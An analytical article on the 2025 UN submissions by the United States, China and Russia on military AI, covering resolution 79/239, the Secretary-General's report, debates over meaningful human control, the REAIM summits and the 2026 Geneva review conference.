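# What the United States, China and Russia told the UN about military AI in 2025

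## How the 2025 report was made and whose views it contains

On 5 June 2025 the Secretary-General of the United Nations, António Guterres, issued the organization's first report on artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces. The report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), is numbered A/80/78 and runs to 151 pages. Only about ten pages summarize what governments told the UN and present Guterres's conclusions. Nearly all the rest reproduces the governments' replies. The United States, China and Russia each sent written views, known as submissions, but the American one is missing from the printed document.

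### What military AI covers

Diplomats have argued about military AI for more than a decade, mostly with lethal autonomous weapons systems in mind. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have many other uses for AI. Intelligence staff can use it to search large sets of surveillance data for signs of a threat, decision-support software can give commanders options, and logistics units can predict which vehicle parts will soon need replacing. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), also lists border security and operations against pirates.

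Software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person still decides whether to strike, but its proposals may influence whom an army attacks. Egypt made roughly this point in its reply to the UN. It wanted governments to concentrate on target selection and on command and control, and to spend less time on logistics and surveillance, which it considered less disruptive.

### The forums

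Much of the disagreement between the powers is about where to hold the discussion, so each forum's membership and voting rules matter. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, includes all 193 member states and can pass a resolution over the objections of a minority. The Disarmament Commission is also open to every member state. It drafts recommendations and has emerging technologies on its agenda.

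The Group of Governmental Experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that not every state has joined. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a result. The group has led the work on lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2017, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The group's latest mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate elements of a possible agreement, binding or not.

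Until 2024, governments discussed the wider military uses of AI mainly outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. In 2023 the United States separately launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

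### Resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and South Korea, the two founders of the REAIM summits, brought the subject to the First Committee in October 2024. The UN General Assembly's draft text of 16 October lists 22 sponsors, among them the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Another 43 states signed on later, according to the Assembly's record of the draft. Neither China nor Russia appears on either list.

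The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The Assembly's roll call shows 159 states in favor, including China and the United States. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Another 27 states did not vote, including Syria, which had abstained in the committee.

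Russia, Iran and Israel asked for separate votes on paragraphs of the text, and the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will tabulated the results for 13 paragraphs in its *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. No country voted against the paragraph affirming that international law applies to military AI, including international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Five paragraphs each received two votes against, in both the committee and the Assembly. Four of them mention "responsible" AI or its "responsible application", and the fifth requested the report. The table does not name the countries that voted against, but the pattern fits Russia well. In its submission the following spring, Russia accepted existing law and dismissed "responsible" military AI as a Western concept based on criteria not found in that law.

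The resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, summarize them, catalogue existing and emerging proposals for norms, and annex the views in full. It also asked him to invite comments from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. It created no new body and opened no negotiation. The resolution excluded civilian AI and asked governments for views with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", presumably to avoid duplicating the work of the Group of Governmental Experts. Several governments wrote about such weapons anyway, and Egypt argued that no meaningful discussion could overlook them.

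### Who replied

The disarmament office sent its request to governments on 12 February 2025. It printed the replies it received by 11 April and promised to post later ones on its website. The UN's disarmament research institute hoped for a geographically representative set of answers, so it gave governments background reading and a list of points to consider in *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025).

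The report's first annex contains replies from only 31 member states, although 159 had voted for the resolution. Fifteen are European, and Egypt is the only African state. Russia and Iran, which had withheld their support in December, replied in time, as did China, France and the United Kingdom. A second annex contains contributions from organizations, including a dozen civil society groups and one company, Microsoft.

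Bruun and colleagues compare the 31 replies with the response to a similar request in 2024 about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which 73 states answered. They suggest that governments have a stronger capacity to address autonomous weapons than military AI more broadly, or at least more developed positions on them. This seems plausible, but the figure of 31 excludes late replies, at least one of which came from a state with a lot to say.

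That state is the United States. Its submission is in the online Documents Library, where UNODA keeps every reply, including late ones. Since the office printed the views it had received by 11 April, the American text almost certainly arrived after that date. The text is undated, but the United States gave a count of the Political Declaration's supporters "as of March 2025", so it finished writing no earlier than that month. It also wrote that the Secretary-General's report "could contribute" to a more balanced discussion, which suggests that the report had not yet come out. The submission therefore most likely arrived between mid-April and early June 2025. The printed annex has China's views on page 21 and Russia's on page 72 but none from the United States, so someone who reads only the annex could easily conclude that the United States did not reply.

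### Reading the unattributed summary

The summary names almost no governments as the source of a view. Its sentences begin with "several States" or "the view was expressed", and a sentence may be based on one reply or on ten. But the replies are public, so readers can often trace a phrase to a probable source.

| Paragraph | Wording in the summary | Closest submission | Wording there |
|---|---|---|---|
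| 31 | "a tool for launching an invasion and pursuing hegemony" | China | "a tool for invading other countries and pursuing hegemony" |
| 32 | "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms or discriminatory export control" | Egypt | "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms", "discriminatory export controls" |
| 46 | "premature introduction of regulations should be avoided" | Argentina | "general or premature regulations" to be avoided |
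| 50 | Group of Governmental Experts as "the optimal forum" | Russian Federation | "the optimal forum for such discussion" |
| 34 | "meaningful human control" could "hamper legitimate research" | United States | "threaten to hamper legitimate research" |
| 47 | "restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation" | United States | "restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation" |
| 54 | a new UN process "would be inappropriate at this time" | United States | a new regulatory process "would be inappropriate" |

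The summary almost certainly draws on China's reply. The sentence with the phrase about hegemony also contains a plea that states not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, where China's reply has "absolute military superiority". Such a small difference would be expected if two people had translated the same Chinese original. China addressed its plea to all countries, "especially the major Powers", but the summary mentions only states.

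Paragraph 50 presents the opposing views of two governments without naming either. It gives Russia's praise for the Group of Governmental Experts, then the objection that the group's mandate is too narrow and its membership is not universal, which matches Egypt's argument almost point for point. The word "some" in that paragraph leaves open the possibility that other governments shared Russia's view. Guessing which government is behind an unattributed view is risky. For example, the complaint about premature regulation is closest to Argentina's wording, although it sounds like something a great power would write, and Russia did call talks on norms of "responsible" use premature.

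The American matches need more explanation because the text behind them is not in the annex. "Meaningful human control" is a proposed standard, with no agreed definition, for how much control people must keep over the use of force. Paragraph 34 includes the view that the concept could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military uses of AI. The United States made the same two complaints in the same order. Paragraph 47 shares six consecutive words with the American text. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but three together are less likely to be.

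The officials who drafted the summary most likely used the American submission, even though it arrived too late to be printed. The terms of the 2025 report allow for this, because the 11 April cut-off governs what the annexes reproduce, while the summary draws on "submissions received", with no date attached. But this is an inference, and UNODA describes the annexed views as the ones "upon which the report was based", which suggests that the summary did not draw on late submissions. A government that replied on time may also have used the same phrases as the United States, as friendly governments often do after years of negotiating together.

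Even if the inference is right, paragraph 54 misstates the American position in two ways. The United States objected to a new *regulatory* process under the UN. The paragraph leaves out "regulatory", which extends the objection to any new process, even one meant only for discussion. It also adds "at this time", which makes the objection sound temporary.

### The Secretary-General's conclusions

In the final section, Guterres gave his own views. He accepted that AI could make military operations more accurate and reduce human error, which would benefit civilians as well as armies. He saw keeping humans responsible and accountable as the main challenge. He called the Assembly's affirmation of international law "an important baseline" but added that important questions about how the law applies remain unresolved. The United States and Russia were both much more confident than he was that existing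 law was enough.

He also addressed subjects beyond those the Assembly had stressed. On autonomous weapons, he wrote that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use them. He warned that AI could make it easier to develop or acquire chemical and biological weapons, and he asked governments to examine closely how civilian AI comes into military use. He also encouraged regional organizations to work on transparency and confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to share enough about their activities to lower the risk of a misunderstanding.

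His main recommendation, in the last paragraph, is that states use the Assembly session that opened in September 2025 to take concrete steps toward "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He did not specify its form. It could be an open-ended working group, a type of UN body that any member state can join, as some governments had suggested, or something looser.

The replies disagreed on whether the UN should start new talks on military AI, so Guterres had to choose between positions. He favoured talks because governments had so far dealt with military AI largely outside the UN, and he thought the General Assembly had a good record of setting up inclusive talks on new technologies. Russia had told him that additional forums would be counterproductive, and the United States had opposed a new regulatory process. In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, the Assembly scheduled three days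 of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

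## The United States: existing law, national policy and the Political Declaration

The US submission to the UN on military AI, which missed the printed annex, has fewer than 2,000 words. Most of it concerns existing law and the Pentagon's own policies. Only three sentences, about a twentieth of the text, concern the Political Declaration, although this was the main American effort to get other governments to agree to common principles.

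### The argument

The United States expected AI to have some of its largest effects outside weapons, in maintenance, logistics, training, intelligence and decision support. Software can take over tedious tasks, giving people fewer chances to make mistakes.

Armies want to use force efficiently, humanitarians want to limit the incidental harm of war, and the United States saw a "basic convergence" between the two, on which the rest of its argument depends. For example, a commander who knows where civilians are can avoid them. The United States listed four other benefits: munitions that disarm or destroy themselves, better forecasts of an attack's effects, automated help with finding and engaging targets, and less need for troops to fire back at once in self-defense. The list comes from a paper the United States wrote for the Geneva talks in 2018, which is cited in the submission's only footnote.

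The US legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, which the United States calls the law of war. Under that law, a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it, so a government needs no permission to adopt a new one. No rule prohibits AI as such. Computers have calculated firing tables for artillery, helped to aim ships' guns in the Second World War and now help to run the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, all without legal controversy. The rules on attacks apply whatever tools the attacker uses. People and states remain responsible for what they do with AI, and the Pentagon's Directive 2311.01 provides for reporting and investigating possible violations.

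The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose reply UNODA printed in the report's second annex, agrees with much of this. It too wrote that humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit military AI, and that the people who use a system must comply with the law, since a machine cannot. But it treats existing law as a starting point that governments may need to add to for some uses of AI, and it wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons now.

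The United States instead presented its own practice as a model, using the phrase "gold standard" four times, once in a heading. It cited the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, its requirements for testing and system safety, and its policy on autonomy in weapons, the first issued by any military. It also pointed out that it publishes many of these policies. Publication helps other governments see what the Pentagon has promised, but they cannot enforce those promises.

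The United States said it would resist rules that slow down military AI, because if the technology saves lives, such rules will lead to more deaths. It would continue to take part in international discussions, including those of the Group of Governmental Experts, but it opposed a new UN regulatory process, which it thought would undermine international peace and security.

The General Assembly had also asked about challenges, but the submission mentions them only in general terms and does not describe any specific way AI could cause harm.

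### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. It has ten measures for oversight, accountability and technical assurance, and the United States gave three as examples: training personnel, establishing well-defined uses and testing systems rigorously. A navy that bought software to spot mines, for instance, would define the software's use in advance, test it on that task and teach the crew where it tends to fail.

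The United States counted 58 states that had endorsed the declaration as of March 2025 and joined a forum for putting its measures into practice. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, these states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. So the United States was recommending to the UN a forum that had already stopped working or was about to. The declaration still exists as a text, but the process was no longer active by the start of 2026.

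The declaration had received little more space a year earlier, when the United States gave it one paragraph in a 16-page response to the UN's 2024 request about lethal autonomous weapons systems. The rest of that response was much more supportive of international rules. The United States wrote that it wanted to build a consensus on norms of responsible behavior, and it described the Group of Governmental Experts as working toward "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

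The United States also promoted draft articles it had written with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under these articles, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, or to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. The articles spelled out what existing law means for a new type of weapon, which the United States thought more useful than repeating that the law applies.

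None of this is in the 2025 submission. That may be partly because the UN had asked about uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. But this does not explain the change of tone, which is probably due to the new administration that took office in January 2025.

### Would "meaningful human control" forbid a guided missile?

The United States dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan and warned that such vague standards could prohibit uses of AI that many militaries have relied on for decades. One of its own examples of accepted technology is the "lock-on-after-launch" missile, which a crew can fire before its sensor has found the target. The missile flies toward the area where the crew expects the target to be, searches for a matching object, then locks on and steers into it. The United States argued that precise homing weapons, such as the Hellfire and the Javelin, let armies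 use fewer munitions and smaller warheads.

Whether the standard would forbid this missile depends on the version. Some states hold that humanitarian law requires meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues take this to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. The missile fails that test because nobody makes decisions once it is searching for a target. On this reading, the American worry is justified, and some of the governments most committed to responsible AI ought to share it. Ermert reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Jeroen van der Vlugt, the chief information officer of the Dutch defense ministry, called the rule that a human must trigger the weapon outdated even for conventional systems.

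In its reply, which UNODA printed, the Red Cross instead wrote that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty. They need to know how its sensors work, what kind of object will trigger it and how it might fail where they use it. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable to meet this standard, and any that soldiers use to target people directly.

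The Red Cross's version would very likely allow a crew to fire an anti-tank missile at an armored column in open desert, because the crew knows what the sensor responds to and that nothing else there resembles it. If the crew fired the same missile over a town where tanks and buses share the road, they might not be able to predict what it would hit, but existing law would probably forbid that shot anyway. So the Red Cross's version would leave the missile legal and limit where armies could use it.

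Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organizations, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and strong norms for meaningful human control over the use of force generally. Its reply did not define "meaningful human control", so it is unclear what the coalition would do about the missile. This supports the American complaint about vagueness, which I think is a stronger objection than the prediction of a ban.

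In 2024 the United States had given a more careful reason for avoiding the phrase "meaningful human control": control over a weapon is different from judgment about using force. An operator may control every part of a system but exercise "little, if any, judgment", pressing the button by reflex each time the software recommends a strike. Automation can also carry out a person's intentions better than the person could. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The Pentagon therefore requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. The distinction is real, but "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and the practical difference is that the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate.

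The Geneva negotiators have since moved toward a compromise. Bruun and colleagues report that most states in the Group of Governmental Experts came to support "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025, a phrase that covers both ideas and lets the level of control vary. They still disagree about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross consider such control an implicit requirement of existing law, so an army without it would already be breaking the law. The United States considers it useful guidance on how to comply with the law. Russia rejects "meaningful human control" too.

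States also disagree about whether the discussion should include guided missiles. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the group to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, partly because a looser description might include guided missiles. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. In September 2026 the group's negotiations produced a non-binding text that 128 countries agreed to, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Such a text cannot by itself make human control a legal duty.

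### Does efficiency protect civilians?

The American case against new rules relies heavily on the claim that efficient armies spare civilians. The Red Cross accepts that they can. In the reply that UNODA published, it wrote that careful use of AI could reduce the risk to civilians by giving commanders faster and fuller information. It had already recommended that forces fighting in cities use open online sources to find out where civilians are.

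The Red Cross had doubts about how decision-support systems work in practice. These systems combine material such as satellite images and phone signals to recommend a course of action. They work best with good data and well-defined goals, which are both scarce in war. Enemies deceive each other and change their tactics, so data from before a conflict can soon become unrepresentative. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. The Red Cross feared that a person might become a "human rubber stamp" who approves attacks without assessing whether they are lawful. This person closely resembles the button-pressing operator in the American submission of 2024.

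Stop Killer Robots argued that this has already happened. It cited an investigation by *+972 Magazine* and a Human Rights Watch briefing on Israel's use of digital tools in Gaza. According to the reports it relied on, AI systems suggested people to strike, and humans quickly approved large numbers of these suggestions with minimal checking. The campaign concluded that the systems, alongside other tools, had contributed directly to massive harm to civilians.

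This evidence concerns only one army in one war, and it cannot show how many civilians would have died if the same army had fought without AI. The Red Cross mostly explained how things could go wrong and did not count casualties. But the United States offered no figures either for its more sweeping claim that using AI to make operations more efficient "also will save lives".

The Gaza reports do point to a gap in the reasoning. Efficiency can mean less harm per strike, or more strikes. Suppose AI halves the number of civilians killed in each strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths then rise by half. AI's effect on civilians therefore depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to attack more of them. The United States limited its claim to "professional, law-abiding militaries", which largely assumes that commanders will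 use the time to check targets.

### The "gold standard" in 2026

When a government offers its own policies in place of international rules, it matters how long those policies will last. The American submission quoted a promise to lead in "responsible" use from the 2018 AI strategy, but the Pentagon had adopted another strategy in 2023, and it released a new one on 9 January 2026. Just Security found that the new document mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and permits "any lawful use" of AI. This is consistent with the submission's legal position that whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed, but less consistent with its position that Pentagon policy adds something to the law.

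The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so that version was in force when the United States wrote to the UN. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

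A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, expressing concern about a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

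The revision may be stricter or looser than the 2023 text. Either way, a president can order the central American policy on autonomous weapons rewritten in three months, and other governments have no say. Congress could make the rules more durable by putting them into law. A Senate panel has approved some rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

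### The summit at A Coruña

At the third REAIM summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States declined a chance to support common principles without a treaty or a UN process. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, and that neither the United States nor China did. Ermert put the number present at 80.

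More governments signed later. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports 40 endorsements by 26 February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. That is still fewer than the 50 or more governments that endorsed the first summit's document and the 60 or more that endorsed the second's. The United States had supported both documents, while China had supported only the first.

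The accounts of the summit do not include an American explanation. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those of earlier years. Neither the delegates nor Afina spoke for Washington. The closest thing to an official reason predates the summit. In October 2025, the United States voted against a follow-up UN resolution, objecting to a "global governance regime" with central control over AI and over American forces, Just Security reports.

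The A Coruña document would not have created such a regime. Its 20 principles are non-binding, and it encourages information-sharing only "where consistent with national security". It also calls for rigorous testing and for training the people who operate military AI, two of the three measures that the United States had picked out from its own Political Declaration a year earlier. The United States therefore seems to have objected at least partly to making such commitments jointly, and not only to their content.

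## China and Russia: restraint by the major powers, and no new forums

China did not endorse the A Coruña document either, although ten months earlier it had recommended two of the same measures to the UN: testing military AI and training people to use it. China's reply is dated 11 April 2025, the deadline for inclusion in the printed annex, and Russia's is dated 10 April. China wrote mostly about how powerful countries should behave. Russia wrote at greater length and spent much of its reply arguing against new rules and new forums.

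### China's principles and proposals

China presented its reply as a continuation of two earlier documents. In 2021 it submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Group of Governmental Experts meets. The paper made recommendations on eight subjects, including strategic security, risk management and rule-making. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative is a general proposal for how countries should govern AI. It calls on all countries, "especially the major Powers", to be prudent and responsible about military uses.

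In 2025 China set out five principles, of which the most distinctive is restraint. Countries may build "legitimate national defence capabilities", but they should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority" or to undermine the legitimate security interests of others. China wanted to prevent misunderstandings and an arms race. The worry is reasonable, because a government that expects a rival to win the next war with AI may rush its own AI into service before testing it properly.

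China also wanted a "people-centred approach", in which humans bear final responsibility and "relevant weapons systems" stay under human control. China's other three principles are more conventional. Military AI should serve peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce civilian casualties. Governments should assess risks early and limit proliferation without hindering innovation. The UN should play its "due role", and many countries should help write the governance frameworks.

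For the next stage, China proposed clear guidelines, better governance and more international cooperation. The guidelines should keep AI from becoming a tool for invasion or hegemony. Governance would include a system for testing AI and sorting it into tiers. For example, software for scheduling truck repairs might need only a light check, while software for choosing targets might need a strict one. But countries would write their own laws, "based on their national conditions".

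On 21 April 2025 China published its own English version, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), on its Foreign Ministry's website. The phrases "absolute military advantage" and "launching an invasion and pursuing hegemony" appear in both this version and the unattributed summary in the Secretary-General's report, so the officials who drafted the summary probably worked from China's English text rather than the UN's translation.

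Two other differences between the versions affect the meaning. Only the ministry's text bases testing on "AI risk levels". China asks for "universal participation" in governance frameworks in the UN's translation, but for "broad participation" in the ministry's text. Universal participation would rule out almost any forum outside the UN, while a large summit might count as broad.

### What China left out

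China did not define human control or specify which weapons are "relevant". An officer who approves a hundred targets in the morning and lets drones attack them all day could claim to be in control, as could a soldier who watches a single drone until it hits. Both claims would fit China's wording, although governments in Geneva argue mostly about the difference between these two standards.

The promise about military superiority is weak too. Hardly any country could achieve *absolute* superiority over its rivals, so a government could pursue a very large lead and still claim to comply. The promise also concerns a government's aims, which outsiders can only guess at. China proposed no inspections and no body to receive reports. Inspections would be difficult in any case, since drones that look identical can run different software, and an army can change the software after the inspectors leave.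 China did not propose a treaty or argue against one.

China also named no military policy of its own and described no system that its forces use or are developing, which makes it hard to judge whether it follows its own advice. The United States listed its directives and strategies, and Russia at least mentioned a concept paper on AI weapons that its armed forces adopted in 2022. China came closest to addressing its own conduct when it wrote that it has always taken part in the governance of military AI in "a responsible and constructive manner", and that countries are entitled to legitimate defense. Most of what any army builds could be described as legitimate defense.

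### The Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026

Human control came up again when President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

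Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he also described the agreement this way: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

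The first promise would apply to a drone choosing between two trucks, but the second would not, because one drone strike is not a major operation. On the second reading, the agreement would forbid almost nothing that armies do today, because a general who ordered an offensive would comply even if autonomous weapons then picked every target without further human involvement.

No written statement released after the meeting records the agreement, so it is unclear which version the presidents accepted, if either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is weak evidence of a new commitment because China had already asked for human control of weapons in its 2025 reply. The meeting also did not bring the United States closer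 to supporting governance through the UN, as China does. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The two governments had put more practical steps in writing during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but does not specify whether the channel covers military incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an American drone malfunctioned and flew at a Chinese ship, a working communication line between the two navies could matter more than a general promise about human control.

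### Russia: no new rules, and control as each state sees fit

Russia opened its reply by welcoming resolution 79/239, which it had voted against less than four months earlier. It did not explain the apparent change in position. The welcome was most likely a courtesy, since Russia then rejected the idea of "responsible" military AI that recurs throughout the resolution.

Like the United States, Russia believed that existing law was enough. It saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions or for adapting humanitarian law to AI. It also responded to a moral argument that the United States had not addressed. Since 1899, treaties on the laws of war have invoked "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" to protect people in cases that no specific rule covers. Opponents of autonomous weapons cite these principles to argue for a ban. Russia replied that they cannot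 be the sole and sufficient reason to prohibit a weapon.

Russia wanted states to agree on a definition of AI-based weapons before setting any rules. It said the definition should describe the types of system, allow for how they might evolve, and mean the same thing to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It also said the definition should not limit technological progress or rest on a weapon's functions alone. The condition about functions is a problem for the Geneva talks, where most descriptions of an autonomous weapon start from its functions, such as selecting and attacking targets. A shared vocabulary would help negotiators, but a government that wanted no rules could delay them for years by arguing over these demanding conditions.

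Russia argued that automation already makes weapons accurate enough to comply with the law, and that AI can outperform human operators. It said AI would reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, or "their moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Read charitably, the last phrase means that a machine will not kill civilians out of religious hatred, but a soldier's conscience can also prevent a crime. According to UNODA's summary, several governments told the UN they feared AI would leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning.

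Russia is less of an outlier on human control than its rhetoric suggests. It accepts that humans are always responsible for decisions to use force. It holds the official who orders a weapon's use responsible for that use, and developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions. It lists eight ways to exercise control, including limits on target types, on where and how long a weapon operates, and on who may use it. The limits on targets and location overlap with what the Red Cross wants.

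However, Russia would let each state choose among these methods, and wrote that direct control "need not be the only option". It also wrote that "a human operator or an upper-level control system" should be able to step in and switch a weapon off. An upper-level control system could be another machine, and letting software supervise a weapon in this way is hard to reconcile with Russia's insistence on human control.

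Russia dismissed "meaningful human control" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as political terms. But its own list of controls starts with increasing weapons' "reliability and fault tolerance". Since Russia recommends some of the same measures itself, it seems to object to other governments turning such terms into obligations.

Russia also wrote that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to humanitarian law. It was then in the fourth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it supported the claim only by describing its laws, regulations and training programs. More usefully, it proposed that states share how they apply the guidelines on AI weapons that the Convention's members approved by consensus in 2019. Such exchanges could show whether national policies have any effect, if governments were candid.

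### Is the Group of Governmental Experts the best forum?

Russia wanted to keep the discussion in the Group of Governmental Experts, with the UN Disarmament Commission taking up whatever other forums leave out. It thought any additional forum would fragment the work. It was particularly hostile to the REAIM summits, which it called "non-inclusive" events organized by "a group of Western States". There is some support for calling them non-inclusive, because fewer than half of the world's countries attended the summit in A Coruña. The claim about Western organizers is harder to defend, because South Korea hosted the Seoul summit with Kenya, Singapore, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

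The Group of Governmental Experts is not fully inclusive either. Russia objected to forums that leave out "the overwhelming majority" of UN members. The Convention has 128 parties, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), or about two thirds of the UN's membership. The General Assembly, which includes every UN member, is the better choice on inclusiveness.

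Another difficulty is that the group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems, which largely leaves out software that recommends targets to a human commander. Russia wrote that the group's discussions already go beyond those weapons. Egypt raised both objections and called the group's progress "quite minimal". Like Russia, it feared competing processes, but it concluded that the UN should bring the whole subject into a single new process open to everyone.

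Russia's strongest argument is for deciding by consensus. It valued the group for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defense interests, and it warned against talks that leave out the main developers of AI weapons, among which it counted itself. If those countries reject a treaty, it may bind only governments that would not have used the weapons anyway. Under a consensus rule, everyone has to look for terms that the major military powers can accept.

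### The review conference of November 2026

That argument was soon tested when the Convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, where they could decide to start negotiating a new protocol. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on the first day. The dispute was over the rights of observers, which was odd for a government that had criticized other forums as non-inclusive. A day earlier, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported diplomats' predictions that Russia would challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organizations, such as the European Union, speak.

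Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Magnus Løvold, who works for the campaign group Lex International, described what followed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters had weakened their proposal from a "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

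Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference had dropped both by half past three, and it agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Governments accepted very little by agreeing to this wording, whereas agreeing to negotiate prohibitions would have meant accepting that there should be some.

Campaigners blamed both Russia and the United States, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. Løvold described specific Russian objections on the last night, while he accused the United States only in general terms of helping to weaken the text. He wants a treaty, and he bases part of his account on what delegates said in the corridors about a closed meeting. But Associated Press also reported that advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia.

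Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short. It is some progress, since the group's previous task was to formulate elements of a possible agreement and it now has to draft the agreement itself. However, Guterres had hoped for a binding deal by the end of 2026, and the new deadline is two years later.

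The conference exposed a weakness in Russia's defense of consensus, which is that a veto encourages compromise only if every party prefers some agreement to none. Russia had told the UN in 2025 that it saw no grounds for new restrictions, so it had little reason to compromise. Its delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia was consistent about the substance, but its conduct supports the critics' view that the group cannot produce binding rules while Russia opposes them. Russia also does not insist on consensus everywhere. Days later, another UN committee approved its resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, despite a British complaint that the text lacked consensus, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

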